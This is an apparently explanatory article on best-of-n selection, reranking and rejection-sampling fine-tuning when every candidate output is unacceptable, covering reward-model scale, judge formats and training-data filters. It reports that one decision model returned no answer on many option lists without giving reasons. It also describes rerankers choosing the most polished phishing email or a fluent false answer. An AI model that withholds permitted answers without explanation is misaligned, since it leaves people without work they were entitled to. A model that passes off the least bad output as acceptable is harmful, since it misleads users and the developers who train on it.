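# Best-of-n selection and reranking when every candidate output is unacceptable

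## Why picking the best candidate does not show that it is good enough

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better output from a language model without changing the model. A language model writes by sampling one likely word after another, so the same prompt produces a different answer each time. In best-of-n, the system generates n answers to one prompt, a judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers use this method to choose what a chatbot shows its users and which outputs go into the next model's training data. Reinforcement learning for language models often relies on a related comparison of outputs for the same prompt.

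Each of the n outputs is a candidate, and the candidates for one prompt form a pool. The judge can be a person, a suite of software tests, a language model with grading instructions, or a reward model, which developers train, usually on human comparisons, to score outputs numerically. A candidate is acceptable if it meets a stated standard, such as safety or correctness, that does not depend on the other candidates. A failing pool contains no acceptable candidates.

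### The rule always returns something

Written out, the rule for a prompt x and candidates y₁ to yₙ is short:

winner = the yᵢ with the largest score r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

Best-of-n selection returns the candidate with the highest score, using a tie-break if needed, so it always picks something from a non-empty pool and cannot reject every candidate. When n = 1, for example, the only candidate wins whatever it contains. If every candidate is unacceptable, the system returns what Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call the "least bad" option.

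Even a judge that ranks every candidate correctly does not make the best one good enough. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that no judge can achieve higher expected quality in best-of-n, from the same samples, than a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly. But that model can only select the best output in the pool, and if every candidate falls below the standard, so does the one it selects. The usual measure of a reward model's accuracy has the same limit, because it counts how often the model puts two outputs in the right order, regardless of how good either one is.

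Judges evaluate candidates in one of three ways. A pointwise judge scores each candidate separately, for example from 0 to 100. A pairwise judge compares two candidates and picks the better one. A listwise judge ranks the whole pool at once or picks the best candidate from it.

Pointwise scores could reveal a failing pool, for instance if a judge gave every candidate 5 out of 100, but best-of-n keeps only their order. Pointwise scoring can also be worse at selecting the best candidate. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Over 7,000 pairs of answers, separate 0–100 scores produced a tie 59.8% of the time. Asking the same model which of the two was better cut ties to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible gain over random choice from 21% to 61%, though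 some deliberately easy pairs inflate both shares. The pairwise format selected much better in this test, but it gives no score to compare with a standard, and even a tie could mean that both answers are good or both are terrible.

That "share of the possible gain", which Landesberg calls recovery, is a sensible measure of selection, but it cannot show whether every candidate is unacceptable. It sets random choice at 0% and the best available candidate at 100%. If four answers have true quality 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.00 on a scale that runs to 1, a judge that picks the first has a recovery of 100%, but the user still gets an answer with a quality of 0.10.

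Prompts with no acceptable candidate may be common. In Landesberg's main dataset of 5,000 prompts, 81% of the variance in the reference quality labels was between prompts, and some prompts got worse answers from every candidate. The other 19% was between candidates for the same prompt, and this is the only variation best-of-n can use.

### Comparison data fix no zero point

If a reward model learns only from comparisons, nothing in the data guarantees that its scores have an absolute meaning, with positive numbers marking good answers and negative numbers marking bad ones.

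Developers collect comparisons because people find them easier than grades. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the point, a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate. To turn these choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes its classical use, estimating the ability of players from the results of their games. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the model sets

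P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

Adding a constant c to both scores does not change their difference, since (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). The predicted probabilities and the training loss also stay the same, so the data cannot determine c. Because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise*. Comparing answers across prompts would fix the prompts' constants relative to one another, but would still leave one constant undetermined for the whole dataset.

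Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and the model writes three, which differ only in polish. The reward model scores them 2.1, 1.4 and 0.7. The table shows these scores, the same scores minus 5, and the scores after centring (shifting them so they add up to zero).

| Harmful answer | Score | Score minus 5 | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, polished | 2.1 | −2.9 | 0.7 |
| B, usable | 1.4 | −3.6 | 0.0 |
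| C, clumsy | 0.7 | −4.3 | −0.7 |

In all three columns, A beats B with probability 67%, B beats C with probability 67%, and A beats C with probability 80%, so best-of-n returns A in each. The same comparisons support both the first column, which might look like scores for three decent answers, and the second, which might look like scores for three answers the judge rejected. Three excellent answers to a harmless question could also receive 2.1, 1.4 and 0.7 if raters preferred one over another at the same rates.

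The centred column follows a common convention. The model's scores are not unique until their location is fixed, so statisticians often add a constraint that fixes it. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to sum to zero. Under that convention, the best candidate in any pool gets a positive score unless all the candidates tie. The best phishing email in a pool can therefore get a positive score, which means only that it is better than the pool's average.

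The missing constant never affects the choice among candidates, but it matters once one of the options is to stop. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) discusses the equivalent problem in reinforcement learning, where two reward functions that differ by a constant can fit the preference data equally well but have different optimal policies. If an agent earns a reward at every step and can end the task early, adding a constant to each reward can make continuing attractive when stopping was best. In best-of-n, stopping corresponds to returning no candidate (the reject-all option), and comparisons between answers contain no information about the value of that option.

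Raters notice when both answers are bad. Rho and Lee point out that raters for one public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, could label a pair "Neither response is valid", but that the dataset's makers excluded samples with this label during preprocessing. This left winners and losers but removed the evidence about pairs in which both answers failed.

This argument concerns only what the data determine. Actual reward models could still end up with informative levels, because a single network scores every prompt and may apply what it learned from one prompt to another. Evidence from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski suggests that this happens to some extent. They took six reward models and a set of responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the top-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's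 average score, which leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. The selected responses got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the raw levels had contained useful information. However, three of the six models had learned from ratings rather than comparisons alone, and ratings do constrain the level.

The same experiments also show that the level of a reward model's scores is only loosely tied to quality. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, but 34% to 64% of the variance in the reward models' scores lay between prompts. For five of the six models, a score cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the first dataset kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase could reflect better responses, since the two datasets differ in where the responses came from and who rated them. Still, I would treat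 the level of a reward model's score as weak evidence of quality, and not as proof that an answer is acceptable.

### How often a pool fails

Let p be the chance that a single candidate for a given prompt is acceptable. If the candidates are independent, the chance that all n are unacceptable is

P(failing pool) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Rho and Lee use p = 0.05 as their cut-off for a hard prompt. At that value, a pool of 8 fails about 66% of the time and a pool of 32 about 19% of the time. Getting the failure rate below 1% takes 90 candidates. With p = 0.01, a pool of 32 still fails 72% of the time, and getting below 1% takes 459 candidates. With p = 0, every pool fails, whatever its size.

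The formula assumes that samples are independent. That is reasonable when the system draws each candidate afresh from the same model, with the same prompt and settings. The assumption fails when the model writes later candidates after seeing earlier ones, or when candidates share their opening sentences. If one bad candidate makes the others more likely to be bad, pools with no acceptable candidate are more common than the formula predicts.

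A subtler mistake is to use the average p to estimate how often pools fail. Suppose 5% of all outputs on a set of 1,000 risky prompts are acceptable. If every prompt has p = 0.05, about 19% of pools of 32 will contain no acceptable output. But the same average could come from 50 prompts on which every output is acceptable and 950 on which none are. Then 95% of pools would fail, and generating more candidates would not help. Real prompt sets presumably lie somewhere in between, and any variation in p across prompts makes failing pools more common than the average implies.

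For a prompt with p above zero, a larger n makes a pool with no acceptable candidate less likely, but it also gives an imperfect judge more bad candidates to overrate. Rho and Lee tested this with a reward model in which a score above zero meant "acceptable", because its training data included choices to reject every response. They counted the cases in which the winner scored above zero but was actually unacceptable. As n went from 1 to 32, the average true quality of the winners rose, but so did the count, from 104 to 210. The setting was narrow (a very small model continuing film reviews, with a sentiment classifier and random noise standing in for human raters), so the size of the effect may differ in other systems. More generally, picking the highest score favours candidates whose scores are too high by mistake.

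### Harmful, false and broken outputs

The value of p depends on the standard, and unacceptable outputs differ in what could reveal the problem.

A harmful output, such as the phishing email, violates a policy, which is a rule someone has set about what the system may produce. An output can violate a policy even if its text is true and works as intended. Policies also need interpretation, and two companies can reasonably disagree about which outputs to prohibit.

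A false output conflicts with the facts, so the judge needs access to those facts to detect it, through a reference answer, a source or its own knowledge. Fluency doesn't help the judge detect a false output and can mislead it. With false outputs, p can also easily be near zero. For example, if a question asks why an event happened when it never did, every candidate that accepts the premise is false.

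A broken output is one that fails a test, such as code that doesn't compile or a reply that ignores the requested format. IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated six candidates for each of its prompts and kept the prompts on which all six failed. A test usually takes less effort and leaves less room for dispute than the other checks, but it covers only what its author thought to test.

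Researchers already evaluate best-of-n with a different measure from the one used to select the output. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used their reward models to select among candidate responses to harmful requests and school-level maths problems. They measured how often attacks succeeded for the harmful requests and whether the answers were right for the maths problems. Both measurements need information from outside the candidate pool, which the ranking does not provide.

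A single score does not show which standards an output meets and which it fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model assumes one number determines preferences. The model therefore puts a polished harmful answer and a harmless wrong one on the same scale. An output can also pass one check and fail another, as when working malware passes its tests but violates the policy. When a system must meet several standards, p is the chance that one candidate meets all of them, which can be no higher than the chance of meeting the hardest. If half of the candidates for a coding request run correctly but all of those are malware, no candidate meets both standards and p = 0.

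## How reranking at inference returns a winner from a failing pool

Reranking is the step in which a system orders the candidates for a prompt and returns the top one. To see what happens to a failing pool at this step, take a user who asks in which year Albert Einstein won his second Nobel Prize. He won only one, so any answer that gives a year is false. The model writes four candidates:

- A gives 1935, with a fluent paragraph about relativity.
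- B gives 1929, with a short explanation.
- C gives 1929 in a single sentence.
- D gives 1945 and contradicts itself halfway through.

Suppose the judge knows all four answers are false but still finds A the best written, followed by B, C and D. The table shows its output in four common formats, next to an output it could give for four good answers to a different question.

| Format | Judge calls | Output for the four false answers | Possible output for four good answers |
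|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, 0–100 | 4 | 12, 9, 7, 3 | 96, 93, 91, 87 |
| Knockout | 3 | A beats B, C beats D, A beats C | the same |
| Round-robin | 6 | A 3 wins, B 2, C 1, D 0 | the same |
| Listwise choice | 1 | "1" (meaning A) | the same |

Only the separate scores distinguish the two pools, and best-of-n then discards that information. In the other three formats, the judge never provides it because it isn't asked to.

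### Separate scores

A judge that gives A 12 out of 100 has reported that A is bad, but the user gets A without the 12. (If the judge is a reward model trained only on comparisons, even the 12 has no fixed meaning.)

Reranking can hide even outright disapproval of every candidate. In one existing method, several language-model judges each approve or reject every candidate on one aspect, such as logical soundness, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Guan and Du (2026) used this method as a baseline in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* and broke ties at random. Under that rule, if every judge rejects every candidate, all the candidates tie at zero approvals and the system picks one at random.

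Ties for first place are common when a judge uses only a few distinct scores. In Landesberg's experiments, GPT-5 used about 20 values of the 0–100 scale. Two or more candidates shared the top score in 99% of 500 sampled pools of four, so the winner depended partly on luck.

### Knockouts and round-robins

In a knockout, the judge compares two candidates at a time and the winner advances. The system can use a bracket or match each new candidate against the current leader. Either way, each comparison eliminates exactly one candidate, so after n − 1 comparisons one candidate is always left.

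Guan and Du's method is a knockout tournament among eight candidate solutions. In each match, several judges compare two solutions, each on a single aspect, and the solution with more votes advances. Language-model judges tend to favour a solution because of its position in the prompt, so each judge compares the pair in both orders. If its two verdicts conflict, the system assigns its vote at random. Guan and Du also let judges answer "no preference" because two solutions may be equally correct or equally incorrect.

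Letting judges answer "no preference" keeps some noise out of the vote, but it cannot stop the tournament. If all the judges abstain, a random draw decides which solution advances. Eight wrong solutions could get "no preference" from every judge in all seven matches and still produce a winner, and the record would look the same if all eight were correct. The method did well at finding the better solution, with the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task.

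In a round-robin, the judge compares every pair of candidates, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, and the system counts each candidate's wins. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the wins always add up to the number of comparisons, so the average is (n − 1)/2 wins per candidate, however good or bad the candidates are. With four candidates the average is 1.5, and the leader always has at least that many. A's perfect record in the table means only that it beat three other false answers.

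The extra comparisons in a full round-robin may not improve the ranking. Landesberg compared a round-robin with separate scoring on pools of four, measuring recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that each method achieved. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, recovery over 100 prompts was 26.2% for separate scoring and 12.3% for the round-robin. With GPT-5, it was 79.8% and 68.6% over 40 prompts. The samples are small, but they suggest that the large advantage of pairwise judging on isolated pairs does not necessarily carry over to larger pools.

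### Choosing by index

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a system they call a metacognitive harness, because it uses a model's judgments about its own knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first rates how likely it is to know the answer, then solves the problem and rates its confidence in the result. A small classifier uses the two ratings to decide whether the model should try again. If there is more than one attempt at the end, a fresh instance of the model is given a listwise prompt and asked for the number of the best candidate.

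The prompt tells this judge to select "the SINGLE BEST attempt by its index" and adds, "You are NOT allowed to produce a new answer". The judge must reply through a tool that accepts only a whole number from 1 to the number of attempts and a short justification. The system then copies the chosen answer word for word. If the judge recognises that all four attempts are wrong, it has no number for reporting this. It could say so in the justification, but the user would still get one of the four answers. If the judge repeatedly fails to use the tool, even because it declines to choose, the system returns the most recent attempt.

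The wording is strict for a good reason. Cao and colleagues found that a judge free to write the final answer tended to solve the problem again and produce a new answer, often a wrong one. But the tool prohibits the judge from both writing a new answer and rejecting all the existing ones, and only writing new answers caused the trouble. Allowing the number 0 for "none of these" would let the judge reject every candidate while still preventing it from writing its own answer.

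The model's confidence ratings could also help identify a failing pool, but the harness doesn't show them to the judge. The ratings varied much more between problems (a standard deviation of 0.270) than between attempts at the same problem (a median of 0.048). Cao and colleagues therefore use them to decide whether to retry, but not to select the final answer. This makes sense if the only aim is to find the best attempt, but the variation between problems is useful for deciding whether to return anything at all. On the problems with the lowest initial confidence, the harness raised accuracy from 16% to 42%, so 58% of the answers it returned there were still wrong. The psychological theory behind the harness, Nelson and Narens's account of how people search their memory, does allow a search to end with no answer.

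### Why a tie is not a rejection

A system could count ties to detect failing pools, but the count would depend heavily on the judge's prompt. Landesberg's pairwise prompt offered "TIE" as an answer but warned that "ties are not allowed unless the responses are truly indistinguishable". Guan and Du let judges answer "no preference" without such a warning. Neither option means that both responses are unacceptable, unlike the "Neither response is valid" label in HelpSteer2-Preference.

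A tie shows only how two candidates compare, not whether either is acceptable. Two equally polished phishing emails tie, and so do two equally clear proofs of the same theorem.

The opposite error is probably more common. Candidates A and D are both false, but A is much better written, so an honest judge should not call them equal. Since bad outputs usually differ, a failing pool will often have few or no ties. A rule that rejected pools with many ties would accept such pools and would also reject pools of equally good answers.

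Splitting the tie option into "both good" and "both bad" solves part of the problem. If a "both bad" verdict eliminates both candidates, two such verdicts in the first round of a four-candidate bracket reject the whole pool. However, the usual options, "A is better", "B is better", "both good" and "both bad", overlap. If A and D are both unacceptable but A is better, the judge can truthfully answer either "A is better" or "both bad", and the first answer advances A. The prompt therefore has to specify that "both bad" takes priority whenever neither candidate meets the standard, even if one is clearly better. Asking separately which candidate is better and whether the better one is acceptable avoids the overlap.

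### How often a judge finds a winner

In Landesberg's pairwise test, GPT-5 reported a tie in only 3.9% of 7,000 pairs. It had scored the two answers equally when rating them separately in 3,662 pairs, although the reference labels rated one answer higher. When asked to compare these answers directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time.

The judge's choices agreed with the reference labels 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66.3% when the labels were close together to 94.1% when they were far apart. So the judge could detect differences that the equal scores had hidden.

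This experiment tests how well a judge distinguishes similar answers, not how it handles a failing pool. The reference labels score answers from 0 to 1 with no threshold for acceptability, and the 97.9% rate of non-tie verdicts could come from pairs of good answers, pairs of bad ones or a mixture. I expect a judge would be about as decisive on a failing pool, since bad answers also differ from one another, but this is a guess. The prompt's warning against ties may also have raised the rate.

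A decisive win does not show that the winning answer is good, either. Landesberg found that a larger margin between the two highest separate scores went with a slightly better chance that the judge had picked the best answer (a correlation of 0.06), but also with lower quality in the best answer available (−0.13). Although both correlations are weak, some of the clearest wins came from pools in which every answer was mediocre.

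### What models do when every option is wrong

The closest experimental evidence comes from multiple-choice tests in which researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above" (*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, 2024). Apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, no model chose it more than 48.5% of the time, even when the prompt included worked examples in which it was the right choice. The proposed explanation is that a model may pick whichever option looks least wrong.

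*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) separates the effect of adding "none of the above" as an option from the effect of making it the correct answer. Across 28 models, average accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary questions, 67.4% when the phrase was an extra wrong option, and 35.0% when it was the right answer. These two studies used older models, so current judges may do much better.

Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three recent decision models, Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. These models return a probability for each option instead of writing text, and the probabilities sum to one even if every option is wrong. Munot removed every correct option from lists of software tools, text passages or legal articles, then tested the models on these lists with and without "none of the above".

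| Options in the list, all wrong | Average top probability without "none of the above" | Share of lists on which the model chose "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.49–0.71 | 100% |
| Random tools | 0.74–0.79 | 93–98% |
| Passages selected to resemble the right ones | 0.61–0.67 | 79–88% |
| Human-rights articles, none violated | 0.83–0.87 | 7–37% |

The ranges cover the three models. For the legal lists, the models read the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases and had to say which articles the state had violated. They almost always rejected irrelevant options, but usually picked one when every option was plausible and rejecting it took legal judgment. The average probability they gave their top choice was also highest on these legal lists, so a high probability did not mean that the list contained a correct option.

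Failing pools in best-of-n probably resemble the legal lists more than the random ones, because the model wrote every candidate as an answer to the prompt. This is an analogy, since Munot tested models that select tools, passages and articles, and a judge of full written answers has more text in which to find an error.

One of the three models, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, sometimes rejected a list even without a "none of the above" option. It returned no probabilities for 14,420 of 31,435 lists of random options (46%), compared with about 4% of other lists, excluding those made up of identical copies. It gave no reasons. When Munot resent one refused request with a "none of the above" option added, the model answered it.

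A model can choose by position when nothing else separates the options. Munot also gave the models five identical copies of a correct option, and d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions picked the first copy 76% to 98% of the time. A reranker could likewise favor the first answer in a pool of nearly identical wrong answers.

None of these three studies tests a judge on a pool of harmful outputs, where results could go either way. A judge may recognise a phishing email more easily than a subtle legal error, but a prompt to pick the most helpful email directs its attention away from the harm.

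### A correct candidate can be in the pool and still lose

Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but the user benefits only if the judge selects a correct one. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls the difference between coverage and the accuracy of the returned answers the identifiability gap.

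Cao and colleagues provide a clear example. As a comparison for their harness, they generated four attempts at each of 1,859 science, coding and visual reasoning questions and let reward models pick the best. At least one attempt was correct on 60.5% of the questions, but the selected answer was correct on only 49.8%. Out of every 100 questions, then:

- about 50 got a correct answer,
- about 11 had a correct attempt in the pool but got a wrong answer, and
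- about 39 had a failing pool.

A single attempt was correct 48.3% of the time. The three extra attempts raised coverage by 12.2 points and accuracy by 1.5 points, while the average cost per question rose from $0.29 to $1.32. A language model that read all four attempts and wrote a final answer did better, at 53.7%, but it also returned an answer for the failing pools.

The size of the gap depends on the selector. In the baseline condition of *Correct but Unselectable* (2026), three selectors chose from the same candidates for 512 multiple-choice exam questions. An 8-billion-parameter model that scored the probability of each option reached 32.6% accuracy. Two models that judged the candidates reached 18.8% (1.7 billion parameters) and 23.8% (32 billion).

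Choosing with a judge can even give worse results than choosing without one. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports a test with four candidates for each of 30 questions. The judge chose correctly on 3 questions, compared with 4 for always returning the first candidate and 6 for a majority vote. With only 30 questions, these differences could easily be chance, but the judge produced a properly formatted preference for every question, and nothing in its output indicated that most of the winners were wrong.

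Majority voting needs no judge, but it returns the most common answer, so extra samples help only if that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other answers otherwise. A pool of 10 has a 97% chance of containing the right answer, but as the pool grows, the vote becomes increasingly certain to return the common wrong one. In the Einstein pool, the vote would return 1929, and someone might mistake the agreement between B and C for evidence that 1929 is correct.

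Coverage can also rise slowly as n grows. Bay and Yearick show that if the success rate p varies between prompts according to a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), then for large n the share of failing pools shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α). The exponent α is small when many prompts have success rates near zero. For example, a beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 1.9 has an average p of 5%. By their formula, 73% of pools of 32 and 46% of pools of 3,200 fail. If every prompt had p = 5%, only 19% of pools of 32 would fail.

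### When wrong answers get the highest scores

With an imperfect reward model, accuracy can fall as n grows even though coverage rises. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) attribute this to the upper tails of the scores, meaning the rare, very high values. Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores every wrong one. Whether it does depends largely on the average scores when the pool is small and on the tails when it is large.

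Assume that both sets of scores follow normal distributions, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies at roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), so the set with the larger spread gains more from each increase in n. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, the wrong ones eventually catch up. Setting the two maxima equal and solving for n gives the approximate crossover:

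n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Suppose correct answers score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and one candidate in ten is correct. These assumptions give the following average top scores.

| Pool | Top score among correct answers | Top score among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 9 wrong | 2.0 | 1.5 |
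| 10 correct, 90 wrong | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 correct, 900 wrong | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 correct, 9,000 wrong | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The formula puts the crossover at about 3,000 candidates. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula ignores how many candidates of each kind the pool contains, and small changes in the standard deviations change the result a lot. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.5 instead of 1, the crossover would come at about 7 candidates.

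Real reward models often show the pattern that leads to this reversal. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics and programming. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more. As n increased, accuracy rose and then declined in some settings but kept improving in others.

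They also propose a rule for stopping early. After at least 32 candidates, the system splits the scores into a high group and a low group, treats the high group as a stand-in for correct answers, and estimates whether the crossover has passed. For the reward model with the most frequent declines, this improved accuracy in the cases where a decline occurred. But the rule decides only when to stop sampling. The system still returns the highest-scoring candidate, even in a failing pool, where every answer in the high group is wrong.

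When every candidate is wrong, the reranker picks the highest-scoring wrong answer, and adding more wrong answers only raises the winning score. Under the example's assumptions, the winner of a pool of 100 wrong answers scores 2.5 on average, higher than the 2.0 of a typical correct answer.

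## How rejection sampling turns the least bad candidate into training data

A bad answer chosen by a reranker affects one user, but if a developer trains the next model on it, that model becomes more likely to write similar answers for every user. Developers call collecting training data by saving the chosen answers rejection sampling, although many versions keep at least one answer for every prompt, even when all the candidates are bad.

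### Two procedures with the same name

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a distribution f that is hard to sample directly. The statistician draws y from an easier distribution g and accepts it with probability

f(y) / (M · g(y))

where the constant M is large enough to keep the ratio at or below 1. Each draw faces the test on its own, so ten draws can produce ten rejections, and the statistician then keeps drawing. On average one draw in M passes, and the accepted draws follow f exactly.

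Filtering for acceptable outputs is a special case of rejection sampling. Let g be the model's distribution of outputs for a prompt, and let f be the same distribution restricted to acceptable outputs. If a candidate is acceptable with probability p, then M is 1/p, and the test accepts every acceptable candidate and rejects all the others. When p = 0, there are no acceptable outputs to draw, so the procedure would run forever.

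Many language-model pipelines keep the best-of-n winner for each prompt. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) generate K candidates per prompt and list 1/K as the method's "acceptance ratio". The developer fixes this ratio in advance, whereas the acceptance rate in statistical rejection sampling depends on how many draws pass the test. With K = 8, the pipeline accepts exactly one of the eight candidates for every prompt, even when all eight are unacceptable.

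Keeping the top candidate also gives a different distribution from filtering. If no two outputs have the same score, the probability that best-of-N returns output y is

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show. Here F(y) is the probability that a random candidate scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The formula contains only ranks. Suppose the best output a model can produce for some prompt has a probability of 1%. With 32 candidates, top-one selection returns it 27.5% of the time, whether it is an excellent answer or only the least harmful one.

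### What a failing pool adds to the training set

RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning) repeats three steps. The model generates K candidates for each prompt in a batch, a reward model picks the best candidate for each prompt, and the developer trains the model on the selected candidates. A batch of b prompts always yields b training examples, so a prompt whose candidates are all unacceptable still contributes one bad example. RAFT discards a bad candidate only when the same prompt has a higher-scoring one, although Dong and colleagues describe the method as discarding samples with undesired behavior.

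Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate the winner. It minimizes −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the saved answer y given prompt x, which makes the saved answer more likely. The training example does not record that the judge scored this answer 12 out of 100.

Dong and colleagues used ranks to make the method less sensitive to the scale of the scores. Their reward model also learned only from comparisons, so its scores had no fixed level for a cut-off.

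Meta used the same rule for its chatbot models in *Llama 2* (2023), which calls the highest-scoring answer the "new gold standard". Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidates, and Meta trained the smaller models on the selected answers. A bad answer that scored highest could therefore affect several models. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a library for training language models, also implements the rule, treating the best-scoring response as a positive example.

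There is a reasonable case for training on the best of a failing pool if quality improves in small steps and scores rise as outputs approach the standard. Moving the model towards its least bad outputs could then make later outputs better, until some are acceptable. RAFT can benefit from this gradual progress because it generates new candidates after each round of training. Scores that rise only with polish or fluency don't meet the condition, because a polished phishing email is no closer to a safe response than a clumsy one, and a fluent false answer is no closer to the truth.

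Pipelines for problems with known answers usually train only on candidates that pass a check. *B-STaR* (2024) describes this rule, known as rejection sampling fine-tuning, as an indicator that equals 1 for an output with the correct answer and 0 for any other. Unlike top-one selection, this rule adds nothing to the training data when every candidate is unacceptable, provided the check is accurate.

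An earlier method of this kind, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), keeps the model's reasoning only when it leads to the known answer. When the model gets a problem wrong, STaR provides the correct answer as a hint and has the model generate new reasoning that leads to it. Some prompts can then contribute training examples even though their original candidates failed. However, a correct final answer does not prove that the reasoning is sound, especially when the model was given the answer.

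When there is no known answer to check against, a developer can keep only the candidates that score above a threshold. Whether this filters out a pool of bad candidates depends on whether some score marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable. A threshold of −0.1 worked well in the *B-STaR* experiments, but that number is meaningful only within that scoring system. If the threshold is too low, bad candidates enter the training set, and if it is too high, the pipeline loses prompts that have good candidates as well as those that don't.

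### An example with 200 failing pools

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts and generates ten candidates for each. Nine of the ten are acceptable for each of 400 easy prompts, and only one is acceptable for each of 400 hard prompts. The remaining 200 prompts have failing pools, in which no candidate is acceptable. The table assumes that the judge always ranks acceptable candidates above unacceptable ones and that the filter makes no mistakes.

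| Rule | Examples from easy prompts | Examples from hard prompts | Examples from failing pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top candidate | 400 | 400 | 200, all bad |
| Keep one acceptable candidate | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Keep every acceptable candidate | 3,600 | 400 | 0 |

Top-one selection gives a training set in which 20% of the examples are bad, even though the judge made no ranking errors. Both filters remove all the bad examples but leave the same 200 prompts without training data.

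The filters also overrepresent easy prompts. Easy prompts make up 40% of the original set, 50% of the examples when the developer keeps one acceptable candidate per prompt, and 90% when the developer keeps every acceptable candidate. Limiting each prompt to one example fixes the imbalance between the easy and hard prompts, but prompts with no acceptable candidate are still missing from the training data.

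This bias can persist from one round to the next. The model trains on prompts it can already handle, and unless that training also helps with the others, the same prompts fail again. The missing prompts are especially important when requests are harmful, because the model most needs examples of refusals for the requests it never refuses. If it writes ten phishing emails and no refusals, the filter correctly removes all ten, but the training set then has no example of how to respond to that request.

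A filter that makes mistakes still lets some bad examples into the training data. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of unacceptable candidates, with independent errors. The chance that at least one of ten bad candidates passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so around 80 of the 200 failing pools would contribute at least one bad example. With 20 bad candidates per pool, the chance would be 64%.

### How recent pipelines handle these prompts

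Several pipelines published in 2025 and 2026 check the winner against an absolute standard and drop the prompt or pair if the winner fails. These pipelines may not represent the whole industry, because companies keep many of their methods private. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) make this point about safety training.

Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models*, trained a panel of three models that answer questions about images. Each model wrote 15 answers to a question, and the panel graded them from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness. The pipeline divided each total by 25 and averaged across the panel. It then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one only if the best answer scored at least 0.85 and the gap between the two was 0.75.

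Each grade is at least 1, so no answer can score below 0.2. A gap of 0.75 or more therefore requires a best answer that scores at least 0.95 and a very bad answer in the same pool. As a result, the pipeline drops prompts on which every answer is good as well as those on which every answer is bad. It keeps prompts on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail badly.

Hernandez and colleagues obtained about 300,000 training samples per round from 1 million images. They started each round with extra prompts so that enough would pass the filter. This keeps the training set large, but it replaces the failing prompts with prompts that passed. The filter also relies only on the panel's own knowledge, with no reference answers, so a pool of false answers could pass if the models shared an error.

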